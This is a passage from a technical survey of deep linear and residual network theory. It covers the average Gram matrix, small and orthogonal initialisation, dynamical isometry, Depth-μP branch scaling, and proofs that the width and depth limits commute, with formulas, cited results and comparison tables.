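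This follows from symmetry. Rotating the output of $W_l$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and undoing the rotation in the next layer replaces $W_l$ with $QW_l$ and $W_{l+1}$ with $W_{l+1}Q^T$. This changes neither $P$ nor the distribution of the weights, but $\Gamma_l$ becomes $Q\Gamma_l$. The average of $\Gamma_l\Gamma_l^T$ must therefore be the same in every rotated coordinate system, which is true only of multiples of the identity. For independent non-Gaussian weights with a distribution symmetric about zero, reordering the units and flipping their signs is enough to prove the same result. The target's contribution to the multiple is $\alpha_l\beta_{l-1}/n_l$ times the sum of the squared entries of $P^*$, so the constants of the average first step appear again.

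The output layer has no layer above it in which to undo the rotation. There the average is

$$E[\Gamma_L\Gamma_L^T]=\sigma_L^2\,E\big[\mathrm{tr}(B_{L-1}^2)\big]\,I+\beta_{L-1}\,P^*P^{*T}.$$

When the weights have variance 1, the ratio of the first term to the second grows like the product of all the hidden widths, so the matrix becomes nearly diagonal in wide networks. Deng and colleagues take this as part of the reason Muon suits neural networks. Their simulations confirm the formulas, but the conclusion for the output layer depends on the scaling. In the network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10 and entry variance 1/1,000, the first term is $2.0\,I$ and the second is $P^*P^{*T}$. If the two hidden layers widen to 10,000 units, with entry variance 1/10,000, the first term falls to $0.09\,I$ and the second stays the same, so the off-diagonal entries of the target matter more in wider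 networks.

Even in the hidden layers, the result describes an average over networks. With ten outputs, $\Gamma_l$ has rank at most ten, so in a hidden layer of 1,000 units, at least 990 eigenvalues of $\Gamma_l\Gamma_l^T$ are zero for every draw of the weights.

### Starting with smaller weights

Multiplying every initial weight by $s<1$ multiplies each $A_lB_{l-1}$ by $s^{2(L-1)}$, because the two factors together contain $L-1$ layers, each twice. It multiplies the initial product $P$ by only $s^L$. The time for $P$ to grow by an amount comparable to its own size is therefore of order $s^L/s^{2(L-1)}=s^{-(L-2)}$.

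Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, made this estimate rigorous for networks with one output and very small random weights. In the limit of small steps, with training time equal to the number of steps times the step size, the time for $P$ to reach a length of order 1 is

$$t_e\;\sim\;\begin{cases}\text{constant}, & L=1,\\ \ln(1/s), & L=2,\\ s^{-(L-2)}, & L\geq3.\end{cases}$$

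Up to constants, starting at a tenth of the critical scale delays training by a time of 2.3 with two layers, 10 with three, 1,000 with five and $10^8$ with ten.

After this delay the Gram matrices are very different from the identity. Each $B_l$ with $l\ge1$ is close to a multiple of the projection onto one direction, that of the map learned so far, which here is a single row $\theta$. Only the term with $B_0=I$ still acts equally in all directions. The learning speed is

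$$\|\theta\|^{2(L-1)/L}\,\big(I+(L-1)\Pi_\theta\big),$$

where $\Pi_\theta$ is the projection onto $\theta$. As $\theta$ gets longer, the network learns everything faster, and this acceleration is stronger with more layers.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on the task. Watanabe and colleagues let the $i$-th eigenvalue of the input covariance fall like $i^{-a}$ and the target's coefficient in that direction like $i^{-b}$. The difficulty of the task is then measured by

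$$p=\frac{a+2b-1}{a}.$$

If $p>1$, the target has a bounded length, so $\theta$ stops growing and depth does not change the power of time at which the loss falls. If $p<1$, the target has large components in directions where the inputs vary little. Learning them keeps lengthening $\theta$, and the scaling relations imply that

$$\text{loss}\;\propto\;(t-t_e)^{-pL/(1+p(L-1))}.$$

For $p=1/2$, the exponent is 0.5 with one layer, 0.67 with two and 0.83 with five, and it approaches 1 for very deep networks. At $p=1$, depth affects only a logarithmic factor. An earlier theory predicted the same exponent for all depths because it applied a relation derived for two layers to deeper networks.

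In the formula, time starts at the end of the initial delay, which can be very long in a deep network with small weights. The formula also assumes continuous time. As $\theta$ grows, the network becomes more sensitive to each step and the largest stable step size shrinks in proportion, so most of the advantage of depth may disappear if one counts stable steps instead of time. Watanabe and colleagues also extend the exponents to standard initial weights, for which finite-size effects can delay their appearance.

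### The hidden signals after one step

A single step can also change the hidden signals visibly if it is large enough. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated this change in the limit of infinite width. They divide the output by the width, so the network starts with an output of zero and can change its hidden signals even in this limit. For $N$ examples with $D$ input coordinates and a single target value each, collected in a row $Y$, the Gram matrix after one step is

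$$B_l = I+\frac{\eta^2\,(1^2+2^2+\cdots+l^2)}{N^2D}\;C^TC,$$

scaled so that it equals the identity at the start. The step stretches every hidden layer in one direction, given by the input–output covariance $C=YX^T$. The change is of second order in the step size, as in Theorem 6 of Hacohen and Weinshall, but its size also grows roughly like the cube of the layer number. The factor $\eta^2(1^2+\cdots+l^2)/D$ sets its strength. For $\eta=10$ and $D=5{,}000$, it is 0.02 in the first layer and 7.7 in the tenth.

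Bhandarkar and Hanin then used the changed signals as inputs to ridge regression. The new predictor is the old one multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so the step partly undoes the shrinkage the penalty causes. This can lower the error on new data if the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the target depends on that direction. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, they proved that no step size or penalty does better than ridge regression with the best penalty on the untrained network.

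## Orthogonal weight matrices

The Gram matrix of a critically scaled Gaussian network equals the identity only on average. If every weight matrix is square and orthogonal, the Gram matrix equals the identity in every draw, at any width and depth.

A square matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^TQ=QQ^T=I$. Its columns then have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are its rows. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates or reflects space without changing any length or angle. A random orthogonal matrix here means a draw from the uniform distribution, or Haar measure. Kogler and colleagues define it as the one probability distribution that stays the same when all its matrices are multiplied by a fixed orthogonal matrix. To draw such matrices, Saxe and colleagues generate a Gaussian matrix and compute its QR decomposition, which makes the columns perpendicular one after another. (An exactly uniform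 draw also requires a correction to the signs of the columns, because software picks these by convention.)

### An isometry in every draw

Flipping the sign of any row or column of the matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, so every entry has mean zero and different entries are uncorrelated. Reordering the rows also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the $n$ entries of a column have equal variance. Since their squares sum to 1, that variance is $1/n$. Gaussian entries at critical scaling have the same means and covariances.

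The entries are nevertheless dependent. At width 2, every orthogonal matrix has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{or}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&-\cos\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

so one entry determines the others up to their signs. In wide matrices the dependence between any two entries is slight. The squares of two entries in the same column have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, which is about $-0.01$ at width 100. But a column contains enough such pairs to cancel all the variance of its length.

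For two layers,

$$(Q_2Q_1)^T(Q_2Q_1)=Q_1^T(Q_2^TQ_2)Q_1=Q_1^TQ_1=I,$$

and the same step extends the result to any number of layers. The layers need not be independent, so a recurrent network that applies one orthogonal matrix thousands of times is an isometry too.

If the layers are independent and uniformly distributed over the orthogonal group, their product is also uniformly distributed. The end-to-end matrix of a 1,000-layer network therefore has exactly the same distribution as the weight matrix of a single layer. For a fixed input, the kurtosis of one output is $3n/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the width. At width 100 this is 2.94 at every depth, compared with about 21 for 100 Gaussian layers of the same width.

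### Unequal widths and bottlenecks

A matrix with more rows than columns can still have perpendicular columns of length 1. It then satisfies $W^TW=I$ and maps vectors from the narrower layer into the wider one without changing their lengths.

A layer that narrows cannot preserve the length of every input. Suppose it has 100 inputs and 50 outputs. Its 100 columns lie in a 50-dimensional space, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and their Gram matrix has rank at most 50. The layer therefore sends at least 50 perpendicular input directions to zero, whatever its weights. A later, wider layer cannot recover them, because inputs that differ only in those directions already produce the same output.

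The closest substitute for an orthogonal matrix when $W$ is $50\times100$ has perpendicular rows of length 1, so that $WW^T=I$. It preserves lengths within a 50-dimensional subspace and maps everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero. Averaged over draws, $W^TW$ is $\tfrac12 I$. Multiplying the weights by $\sqrt2$ makes this average the identity, but in every draw $W^TW$ then has 50 eigenvalues equal to 2 and 50 equal to 0.

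The backward signal passes through $W^T$, which is an isometry when the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. In the network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, one can therefore give the first matrix perpendicular columns, the middle one both, and the last one perpendicular rows. Every product that starts at the input and stops before the output then preserves forward lengths exactly. Every product that ends at the output and leaves out the first layer preserves backward lengths exactly. The first gradient step, to first order in the step size $\eta$, is exactly

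$$\Delta P=-\eta L\,G,$$

where $G$ is the gradient with respect to $P$. For Gaussian weights this was only an approximation for wide networks.

The full product is still random in size, because its last layer is a random projection from 1,000 coordinates to ten. Hu and colleagues note that the share of the squared length that survives is distributed like

$$\frac{g_1^2+\cdots+g_{10}^2}{g_1^2+\cdots+g_{1000}^2},$$

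with independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_i$. Its relative variance is 0.198, hardly less than for Gaussian weights in all three layers. The difference appears with depth. If the network has a hundred hidden layers of width 1,000, the relative variance is 0.47 with Gaussian weights and still 0.198 with orthogonal ones.

### Learning times as depth grows

Saxe and colleagues tested whether this affects training. They trained their digit-recognition networks of width 1,000 at fifteen depths, up to 99 layers. For each depth they tried twenty step sizes and kept the one that took the fewest steps to bring the training error below a fixed threshold, set close to the lowest error a linear network can reach.

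With independent weights at critical scaling, the number of steps grew with depth. With orthogonal weights it stayed flat. The gap was modest at about six layers and widened in deeper networks. (The paper plots the times without listing them. It also calls the independent weights Gaussian in the text and uniform in the figure caption, but at this width the two should behave almost identically.)

Saxe and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the spread of the singular values. A deep Gaussian product strongly shrinks most directions, so errors in those directions hardly reach the early layers. Vanishing signals cannot explain the slowdown, because at 99 layers the depth-to-width ratio is only 0.1 and a typical signal keeps about 90% of its squared length.

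Their theory covers networks in which the principal directions of each layer match those of its neighbours and of the task. Each component of the task is then learned separately. If its strength in the network is $u$ and its target is $s$, then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The largest stable step size falls like $1/L$, which cancels the factor $L$. Even with infinitely many layers, learning takes only a finite number of steps more than with two weight matrices. This delay is proportional to $s/u_0$, where $u_0$ is the starting strength, so starting at a thousandth of the target instead of a tenth makes it about a hundred times as long.

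Orthogonal weights make every singular value 1 at the start, which avoids very small starting strengths, but they do not satisfy the theory's assumptions because a random rotation generally does not line up with the task. The finding that learning times did not grow with depth was therefore experimental, and it was not proved until six years later.

### A sufficient width that does not depend on depth

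Hu and colleagues consider networks whose hidden layers all have width $m$. The rank $r$ of the data and the eigenvalue ratio $\kappa$ are the same as in Du and Hu's theorem. The stable rank $\tilde r$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $X^TX$ divided by the largest, and it never exceeds $r$. With $P^*$ for the best linear map and $\|P^*\|$ for its largest singular value, gradient descent from orthogonal weights reaches the best possible loss with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

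$$m\;\geq\;\text{constant}\times\tilde r\,\kappa^2\Big(n_L\big(1+\|P^*\|^2\big)+\ln\frac r\delta\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\geq n_0 .$$

The sufficient width for orthogonal weights does not depend on depth, whereas Du and Hu's sufficient width for Gaussian weights is proportional to it. At the largest step size the theorem allows, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most $1-1/(4\kappa)$. For $\kappa=10$, the excess loss at least halves every 28 steps, whether the network has five layers or 5,000.

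The bound is still far from practical. With ten outputs, $r=100$, $\kappa=10$, $\|P^*\|=1$ and a 10% chance of failure, it can be as large as 270,000 times an unspecified constant.

The proof has the same structure as Du and Hu's. With orthogonal weights, however, the partial products of the weight matrices are exact isometries at the start, up to a common scale, so only their later movement needs a bound. If each weight matrix changes by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its initial singular value, a product of up to $L$ matrices changes by at most a fraction

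$$(1+\rho)^L-1 .$$

This does not get worse with depth, because the step size is proportional to $1/L$, while the size of each layer's gradient and the number of steps needed do not grow with $L$. The fraction $\rho$ is therefore also proportional to $1/L$, and $L\rho$ stays fixed as layers are added. Since $L\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, a large enough width $m$ keeps it below 0.095 and every partial product within 10% of an isometry.

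The lower bound for Gaussian weights applies to widths of order at most $L^{1-\gamma}$, and its proof has to show that small gradients do not soon grow. Near the starting point, the gradients are at most of order $e^{-0.9cL^\gamma}$ for some constant $c$, up to the scale of the weights. To leave this region, some weight matrix must move a relative distance of $e^{-0.6cL^\gamma}$. Even with a step size of $e^{0.2cL^\gamma}$, this takes at least on the order of $e^{0.1cL^\gamma}$ steps, apart from powers of $L$.

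In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the width needed for training grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights but stayed roughly constant with orthogonal weights. They trained on 16 random inputs with 1,024 coordinates each, so even the widest networks, with 1,000 units per layer, were narrower than their input and violated the theorem's second condition, $m\geq n_0$. The first layer had to discard some input directions, but the 16 inputs span only 16 dimensions, which a random projection onto a few hundred coordinates nearly preserves. The condition therefore seems to be needed only for the proof.

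### Dynamical isometry in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian takes the place of the end-to-end matrix. It has the form

$$J=D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes at each unit. Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for a network in which as many singular values of this matrix as possible lie close to a common constant. Even if every $W_l$ is orthogonal, the slopes can spread the singular values out.

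Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated this spread for very wide networks. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the units have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0. Critical scaling then multiplies the entry variance by $1/p$, so the squared slopes are in effect $1/p$ or 0, with mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$. In free probability, the variances of such factors add up along the product. Gaussian weight matrices contribute a further 1 per layer, and orthogonal ones contribute nothing. The eigenvalues of $JJ^T$ therefore have variance

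$$L\,\frac{1-p}{p}\ \ \text{(orthogonal)},\qquad \frac Lp\ \ \text{(Gaussian)}.$$

For ReLU, $p$ is always 1/2. Orthogonal weights halve the variance, from $2L$ to $L$, but it still grows with depth. With ten layers, the largest eigenvalue is 25.8 for orthogonal weights and 54 for Gaussian weights. An orthogonal ReLU network is therefore about as far from an isometry as a linear Gaussian network of the same depth.

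Hard tanh leaves inputs between $-1$ and $1$ unchanged and clips the rest, so sufficiently small signals bring $p$ as close to 1 as desired. Pennington and colleagues suggest $p\approx1-1/L$ for a network of depth $L$. That choice stops the spread from growing with depth, but it leaves a variance of about 1, the same as for one Gaussian layer. Modestly smaller signals bring $p$ closer to 1 and greatly reduce this variance. With 100 layers, reducing the standard deviation of the signals from 0.39 to 0.26 lowers the variance from 1 to 0.01.

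*The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) extended the formula to any nonlinear function by replacing the factor $(1-p)/p$ with the relative variance of the squared slope. The table applies these results to 100 wide layers. The error function is a smooth S-shaped curve, scaled here to have slope 1 at zero. The inputs to both it and hard tanh have mean square 0.1.

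| Function | Variance, orthogonal | Variance, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100 |
| Hard tanh | 0.16 | 100 |
| Error function | 3.0 | 103 |
| ReLU | 100 | 200 |

The advantage of orthogonal weights remains where the network is nearly linear. With Gaussian weights, small signals do not help, because the weight matrices alone contribute a variance of 100.

In the 2017 paper, Pennington and colleagues also trained networks with 200 layers of width 400 on small photographs. As the theory predicts, orthogonal weights clearly beat Gaussian ones in tanh networks with small signals, and made little difference in ReLU networks or in tanh networks with large signals. The ranking was the same under four training methods. The fastest tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU networks, but these networks also differ in their nonlinear function. The comparison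 within tanh networks does not isolate the effect of the spread of singular values either, because at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.5 the Gaussian networks also have strong random fluctuations in signal length.

The best step size for orthogonal tanh networks of depth $L$ fell like $1/L$. The number of steps to reach 25% accuracy grew like $\sqrt L$, whereas in linear networks it had not grown with depth. A signal size that was small, but not as small as possible, kept the singular values close together for longer during training and gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy.

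### Leaky ReLU at low width

These calculations assume infinite width. In narrow leaky ReLU networks, orthogonal weights do not prevent the typical signal from shrinking. For slope $\alpha$ on negative inputs, the usual choice multiplies a random orthogonal matrix by $\sqrt{2/(1+\alpha^2)}$, which keeps the average squared length constant. Kogler and colleagues proved that the Lyapunov exponent is then

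$$\lambda=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2}{1+\alpha^2}+I(n,\alpha)-I(n,1),$$

where $I$ is the integral in their formula for Gaussian weights. The orthogonal matrix turns the signal in a uniformly random direction without changing its length, so subtracting $I(n,1)$ removes the fluctuation that a Gaussian matrix would add. What remains comes from the nonlinear function, which shortens some directions more than others. At $\alpha=1$ the network is linear and the exponent is exactly zero.

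At width 1 the effect is easy to compute. The signal is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each layer multiplies its length by 1.407 or 0.1407 if the slope is 0.1. The average logarithm is $-0.81$. The exponents for wider networks with the same slope are:

| Width | Orthogonal | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.533 | −0.822 |
| 8 | −0.123 | −0.188 |
| 64 | −0.012 | −0.020 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

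After 100 layers of width 64, a typical signal has about 30% of its original length with orthogonal weights and 14% with Gaussian ones. For wide layers of width $n$, the exponent, which is the average change in log length per layer, is about $-0.72/n$ with orthogonal weights and $-1.22/n$ with Gaussian ones, so orthogonal weights reduce this drift by roughly 40%.

A slightly larger multiple of the orthogonal matrix makes the exponent zero, as in Lyapunov initialisation for Gaussian weights. In the earlier polynomial test, this lowered the median training loss from 0.60 to 0.35, and choosing the best of several draws lowered it further, to 0.10. Both losses are lower than those of the corresponding Gaussian networks.

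### The finite-width shift for tanh

Caesar also used orthogonal matrices to test whether the finite-width shift of the edge of chaos comes from the drift of $a_1/N$ per layer in the log squared distance between nearby signals. These matrices preserve the signals' lengths and inner products, so only the nonlinear function can cause fluctuations. A linear orthogonal network has no drift and no shift.

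With a bias variance of 0.05, the theory gives $a_1=-0.51$ for orthogonal weights and $-1.68$ for Gaussian ones. In simulations, the shift of the edge was about four times smaller with orthogonal weights. The drift depends strongly on the size of the signal. These values are for orthogonal weights at width 200:

| Mean square signal | Predicted $a_1$ | Measured $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
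| 0.15 | −0.109 | −0.091 |
| 0.4 | −0.354 | −0.292 |
| 1 | −0.859 | −0.750 |

For the smallest signals the drift almost disappears, while Gaussian weights still give $a_1\approx-1.0$. For the three larger signals, the measured drift is 13 to 18% weaker than predicted, and Caesar has not found the reason. The theory treats the input to each unit as exactly Gaussian, which is not quite true for orthogonal weights at finite width. Caesar suggests this may explain part of the gap but has not calculated the correction. The main mechanism seems right, since it predicts most of the reduction, but the theory is less accurate here than for Gaussian weights.

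Orthogonal weights mattered much more in training than the finite-width correction. In Caesar's 96-layer tanh networks, orthogonal weights raised accuracy at critical scaling from 71.3% to 94.3%. On the edge of chaos, orthogonal networks reached 95.5% with and without the correction.

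## Linear residual networks

Orthogonal weights make a deep network an isometry, but the entries of each matrix then depend on one another. A residual network keeps its weights independent and uses a skip connection to add each layer's input directly to its output. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) recall in *Tensor Programs VI* that before skip connections, adding layers beyond a few dozen often raised the training error. Transformers now have a skip connection around every block.

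With width $n$ in every layer, a linear residual network computes

$$h_l = h_{l-1}+aW_lh_{l-1}=(I+aW_l)\,h_{l-1},$$

where the entries of $W_l$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/n$. The random part $aW_lh_{l-1}$ is the layer's branch, and the branch factor $a$ sets its size.

### The average Gram matrix

For one layer,

$$(I+aW)^T(I+aW)=I+a(W+W^T)+a^2W^TW .$$

The middle term averages to zero and the last to $a^2I$. Holding the earlier layers fixed and averaging over one layer at a time, as for a plain network, gives

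$$E[P^TP]=(1+a^2)^L\,I .$$

With $a=1$, the average squared signal doubles at every layer and reaches about $10^{30}$ after 100 layers. With $a=1/\sqrt L$, it grows by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$, which is 2.59 for ten layers and 2.70 for a hundred, and tends to $e\approx2.72$. With $a=1/L$, the factor is $(1+1/L^2)^L$, which is 1.01 for a hundred layers and tends to 1. For small $a$, the growth factor is close to $e^{a^2L}$, so it stays bounded as $L$ increases only if $a$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt L$.

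This scaling also makes the network less sensitive to errors in the entry variance. If the variance is 10% too large and $a=1/\sqrt L$, the average squared signal grows by a factor of 2.99 over 100 layers instead of 2.70. In a plain network of the same depth, this error multiplies the average squared signal by about 13,800.

### How far one network departs from the average

Now let the weights be Gaussian, and let $u$ be a signal of length 1. The vector $g=Wu$ has independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $1/n$, and

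$$\|u+ag\|^2=1+2a\,u\cdot g+a^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Here $u\cdot g$ has mean zero and variance $1/n$, while $\|g\|^2$ has mean 1 and mean square $1+2/n$. When one squares the whole expression and averages, the terms with an odd power of $g$ vanish, which leaves

$$E\|u+ag\|^4=1+2a^2+a^4\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)+\frac{4a^2}{n}=(1+a^2)^2+\frac{4a^2+2a^4}{n}.$$

As in a plain Gaussian network, the factors of different layers are independent, so the relative variance of the squared output length is

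$$\Big[1+\frac{4a^2+2a^4}{n(1+a^2)^2}\Big]^L-1 .$$

For $a=1/\sqrt L$ the bracket is $1+\frac{4L+2}{n(L+1)^2}$, and the relative variance tends to $e^{4/n}-1$ as the depth grows. At width 100 this is about 4% for any large depth, compared with about 620% for a plain network of width and depth 100.

| Layer (width 100) | Average growth, 100 layers | Relative variance, 100 layers | Relative variance, 1,000 layers |
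|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, critical scaling | 1 | 6.2 | $4\times10^8$ |
| Residual, $a=1$ | $10^{30}$ | 3.4 | $3\times10^6$ |
| Residual, $a=1/\sqrt L$ | 2.70 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Residual, $a=1/L$ | 1.01 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |

A residual branch whose output is $a$ times as long as the signal changes the signal's length mainly through its component along the signal. Relative to the signal's length, this component has variance $a^2/n$, and it changes the squared length by a fraction twice its size. Each layer therefore contributes a variance of $4a^2/n$. With $a^2=1/L$, the $L$ layers together contribute $4/n$, whatever the depth.

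As depth grows at fixed width $n$, the logarithm of the squared length approaches a normal distribution with mean $1-2/n$ and variance $4/n$. At width 100, the squared length typically grows by a factor of 2.66, close to the average factor of 2.72. A Gaussian output unit on top of the last layer has a kurtosis of about 3.1, compared with about 21 in the plain network of width and depth 100.

The whole network can be far from an isometry even when the fluctuations for each input are small. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length and $a=1/\sqrt L$, the inner product of the outputs has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times their average squared length, which is only 14% at width 100. But summing the squares along a row of the Gram matrix, as for a plain network, gives the eigenvalues a relative variance of about 2 when the network is wide and deep, the same as in a plain network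 with two layers. With $a=1/L$, the relative variance is about $2/L$, so the network approaches an isometry as it gets deeper.

### Exchanging the limits at initialisation

For $a=1/\sqrt L$, the relative variance is at most $e^{4/n}-1$ at any depth, so widening the network removes the fluctuations. The average growth of the squared length depends only on depth and tends to $e$ as depth increases. When width and depth both go to infinity, the growth therefore approaches $e$, whether one goes first or they grow in proportion. In a plain network, the outcome depends on the ratio $L/n$.

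Inner products have the same property, because

$$x\cdot z=\tfrac14\big(\|x+z\|^2-\|x-z\|^2\big).$$

In the limit, the network multiplies every inner product by $e$ and leaves the angles between any fixed set of inputs unchanged.

Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved the corresponding result for random ReLU networks with $a=1/\sqrt L$. Each hidden coordinate becomes Gaussian and the inner products between signals approach fixed values, with errors of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt L$. Here the angles do change, by an amount that a differential equation determines, but they do not collapse to zero. In simulations with width and depth 500, the outputs of plain networks were heavy-tailed, while those of residual networks were nearly Gaussian.

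*Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* extends the result to other ways of scaling the branches, and shows that it can fail if each layer also shrinks the direct path. For example, if $a=1$ and every layer's output is divided by $\sqrt2$, the average squared length stays constant. The relative variance is still the one given in the row for $a=1$, so it grows with $L/n$ much as in a plain network.

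### From signal size to Depth-μP

Hayou and Yang trace the $1/\sqrt L$ rule to papers from 2021 and 2022, which showed that the rule keeps signals and gradients at a stable size in very deep random networks. A training rule must also set the size of the weight updates. *Tensor Programs VI* therefore considers branch factors proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$ and weight updates proportional to $L^{-\gamma}$.

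At initialisation, the branches are like independent random steps of size $L^{-\alpha}$, so together they change the signal by about $\sqrt L\cdot L^{-\alpha}$. This stays bounded if $\alpha\geq1/2$. Gradient descent updates, however, push all the layers towards the same change in the output, so their effects add up to $L\cdot L^{-\alpha-\gamma}$, which neither explodes nor vanishes only if $\alpha+\gamma=1$. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha=\gamma=1/2$ and called the result Depth-μP, because it extends maximal update parametrisation (μP) from width to depth.

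Under Depth-μP, plain gradient descent needs no change in step size as depth grows. The gradient with respect to $W_l$ contains one factor of $1/\sqrt L$, and the branch multiplier $a$ contributes another, so the layer matrix $I+aW_l$ changes by order $1/L$. The Adam optimiser normalises the size of each update, which removes the factor in the gradient, so its step size must shrink like $1/\sqrt L$.

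Every choice with $\alpha+\gamma=1$ moves the layer matrices by order $1/L$. In a linear network with one matrix per branch, $\alpha$ therefore determines only how much randomness the network starts with, and $\alpha=1/2$ gives the largest stable amount. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage because, between two layers a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the depth apart, the signal changes by order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with $\alpha=1/2$, but only by order $\varepsilon$ with a larger $\alpha$. They regard a larger $\alpha$ as a waste of parameters, since neighbouring layers then do nearly the same thing. The argument is weaker for linear networks because, as they point out, neighbouring linear layers receive almost identical gradients, so what the layers learn is redundant even under Depth-μP.

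They tested the rule on ReLU networks of width 256 with one matrix per branch and 8 to 1,024 layers, trained with Adam on small photographs. Under Depth-μP, the best step size settled near 0.001 from 64 layers onwards, and the training loss kept falling with depth. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the best step size shifted substantially and the loss was higher.

### The limits also commute during training

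The argument for exchanging the limits at initialisation relies on independent layers, but a single gradient step makes each layer depend on all the others. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, overcame this difficulty for the network

$$f=\frac1n\,\xi^T\Big(I+\frac{W_L}{\sqrt L}\Big)\cdots\Big(I+\frac{W_1}{\sqrt L}\Big)W_0x .$$

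All the weights start as independent Gaussians. The entries of $W_0$ have variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and those of $\xi$ have variance 1. Training changes only $W_1,\ldots,W_L$ and uses one example with target $y$, a squared loss and a step size $\eta$ that does not depend on width or depth. The result extends to several examples and to trainable input and output weights.

The first step shows how the average Gram matrix enters. The output starts close to zero, so the error is about $-y$. The initial signal has mean square $q_0=\|x\|^2/d$. At layer $l$ of a large network, the forward signal has mean square $q_0e^{l/L}$ per coordinate, and the suitably scaled backward signal has mean square $e^{1-l/L}$. Their product is $q_0e$ at every layer, and the output after one step tends to $\eta\,y\,q_0\,e$.

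This convergence holds in probability but not in mean square. At every fixed width, the average squared output after one step goes to infinity with depth because of extremely rare draws in which every layer amplifies the same coordinate. In these draws, the signals and the update to each layer are exponentially large in $L$. The updated network multiplies $L$ such layers, so its output is exponential in $L^2$. The probability of these draws also falls exponentially in $L^2$, but too slowly to offset this growth.

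Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each step, removes the problem. Zhang and Hayou cap the combined change in all the weights at $\eta\tau$ per step, where $\tau$ is a fixed number. For any fixed number of steps $T$, they prove that

$$\max_{0\leq k\leq T}\Big(E\,\big|f^{(k)}_{n,L}-f^{(k)}_\infty\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}\leq C_T\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

where $f^{(k)}_{n,L}$ is the output after $k$ steps and $f^{(k)}_\infty$ is a fixed number. The constant $C_T$ does not depend on $n$ or $L$, so the limit is the same along every path on which both grow.

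The proof first replaces the layers with a continuous process driven by a random matrix that evolves like Brownian motion. The error from this replacement is of order $1/\sqrt L$, with a constant that does not depend on the width. The proof then lets the width grow, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. An induction over the training steps extends both estimates to every step, and clipping keeps the accumulated updates bounded.

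The rate in width is the best possible, because the initial output already has standard deviation $\sqrt{q_0(1+1/L)^L/n}$. The rate in depth is probably too pessimistic. In experiments that fixed either width or depth at 12,288 and varied the other, the error shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ as the width grew and roughly like $1/L$ as the depth grew.

Zhang and Hayou also trained networks at five fixed width-to-depth ratios, from 1:2 to 20:1, on a synthetic regression task and on the classification of simulated particle collisions. The outputs differed in small networks and approached a common value in larger ones. The same happened on the regression task with ReLU, tanh and three other nonlinear activation functions, none of which the theorem covers.

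*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) derives a training limit, under technical conditions, for nonlinear networks with one matrix per branch. At initialisation, the correlation between the forward and backward signals, which share the same matrices, disappears as the width grows. Once training starts, this correlation remains even at infinite width, but its total effect over all the layers vanishes as the depth grows. In networks trained on small photographs for 30 passes through the data, the distance from the predicted limit shrank roughly like $1/L+1/n$.

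### The case for 1/L

The branches of practical networks contain more than one matrix, and this changes the comparison. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, illustrate the problem with a network of width 1 whose branches multiply two weights:

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+L^{-\alpha}w_2w_1h_{l-1}.$$

If each weight changes by order $L^{\alpha-1}$, the branch changes by

$$L^{-\alpha}\big(w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2\big)h_{l-1}+L^{-\alpha}\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h_{l-1}.$$

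The first term is of order $1/L$, as required. The second, which comes from the two weights changing together, is smaller by a factor of order $L^{\alpha-1}$, so the two terms are of the same order only when $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and 100 layers, this factor is about a tenth, and it goes to zero as depth increases. Each branch then learns as if its output were linear in its weights. Settings tuned on a shallow network, where the joint term matters, may therefore not suit a deep one.

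Yang and colleagues had found the same defect in 2023. They saw the best settings shift with depth when each branch had two matrices, and concluded that no pair of exponents preserves both the joint term and the diversity between layers. Dey and colleagues give up the diversity to preserve the joint term.

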